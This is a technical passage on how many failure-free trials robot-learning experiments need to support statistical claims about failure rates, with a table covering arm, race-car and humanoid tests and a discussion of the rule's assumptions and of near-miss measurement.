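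The table shows the exact formula applied to the hardware tests, with every run counted as failure-free. However, the race-car reports give averages, and their limits allow some contact.

| Test | Number without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Arm and cans | 2 layouts | 78% per trial |
| SBSRL on the car, whole runs | 3 | 63% per run |
| SOOPER on the car, first experiment | 5 runs | 45% per run |
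| SBSRL on the car, single trials | 225 | 1.3% per trial |

The two SBSRL rows describe the same data. At a failure rate of 1.3% per trial, a run of 75 trials would include at least one failure 63% of the time. SBSRL's theorem applies to whole runs, so the 63% is the relevant figure. With δ = 0.05, the theorem allows a 10% chance that some policy in the run breaks the limit. Showing by experiment that the chance is below 10% would take 29 runs without a failure, or 2,175 trials.

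Testing for rare accidents takes much longer. To show that a humanoid falls in fewer than one trial in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a fall, which is more than eight hours of movement if each trial lasts ten seconds. If the robot fell once, they would need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. If they changed the policy after the fall, they would have to start counting again.

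The rule also assumes that every run has the same chance of failure and that the test conditions match those in which the robot will work. Learning breaks the first assumption because the policy keeps changing. A hundred trials without a failure by early, cautious policies provide little evidence about a later policy that drives faster. The second assumption can also fail, since results collected with tyres in one arrangement may not apply to a different arrangement.

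Engineers can get more information from each trial by recording how close it came to a failure. Thirty trials in which no can tilted more than 5 degrees are more reassuring than 30 in which the cans often reached 15, even though neither set includes a violation. But estimating the chance of an 18-degree tilt from smaller ones requires an assumption about how quickly large tilts become rare. The estimate also misses failures with a different cause, such as a camera losing sight of a can, which may not show up at all in ordinary trials.
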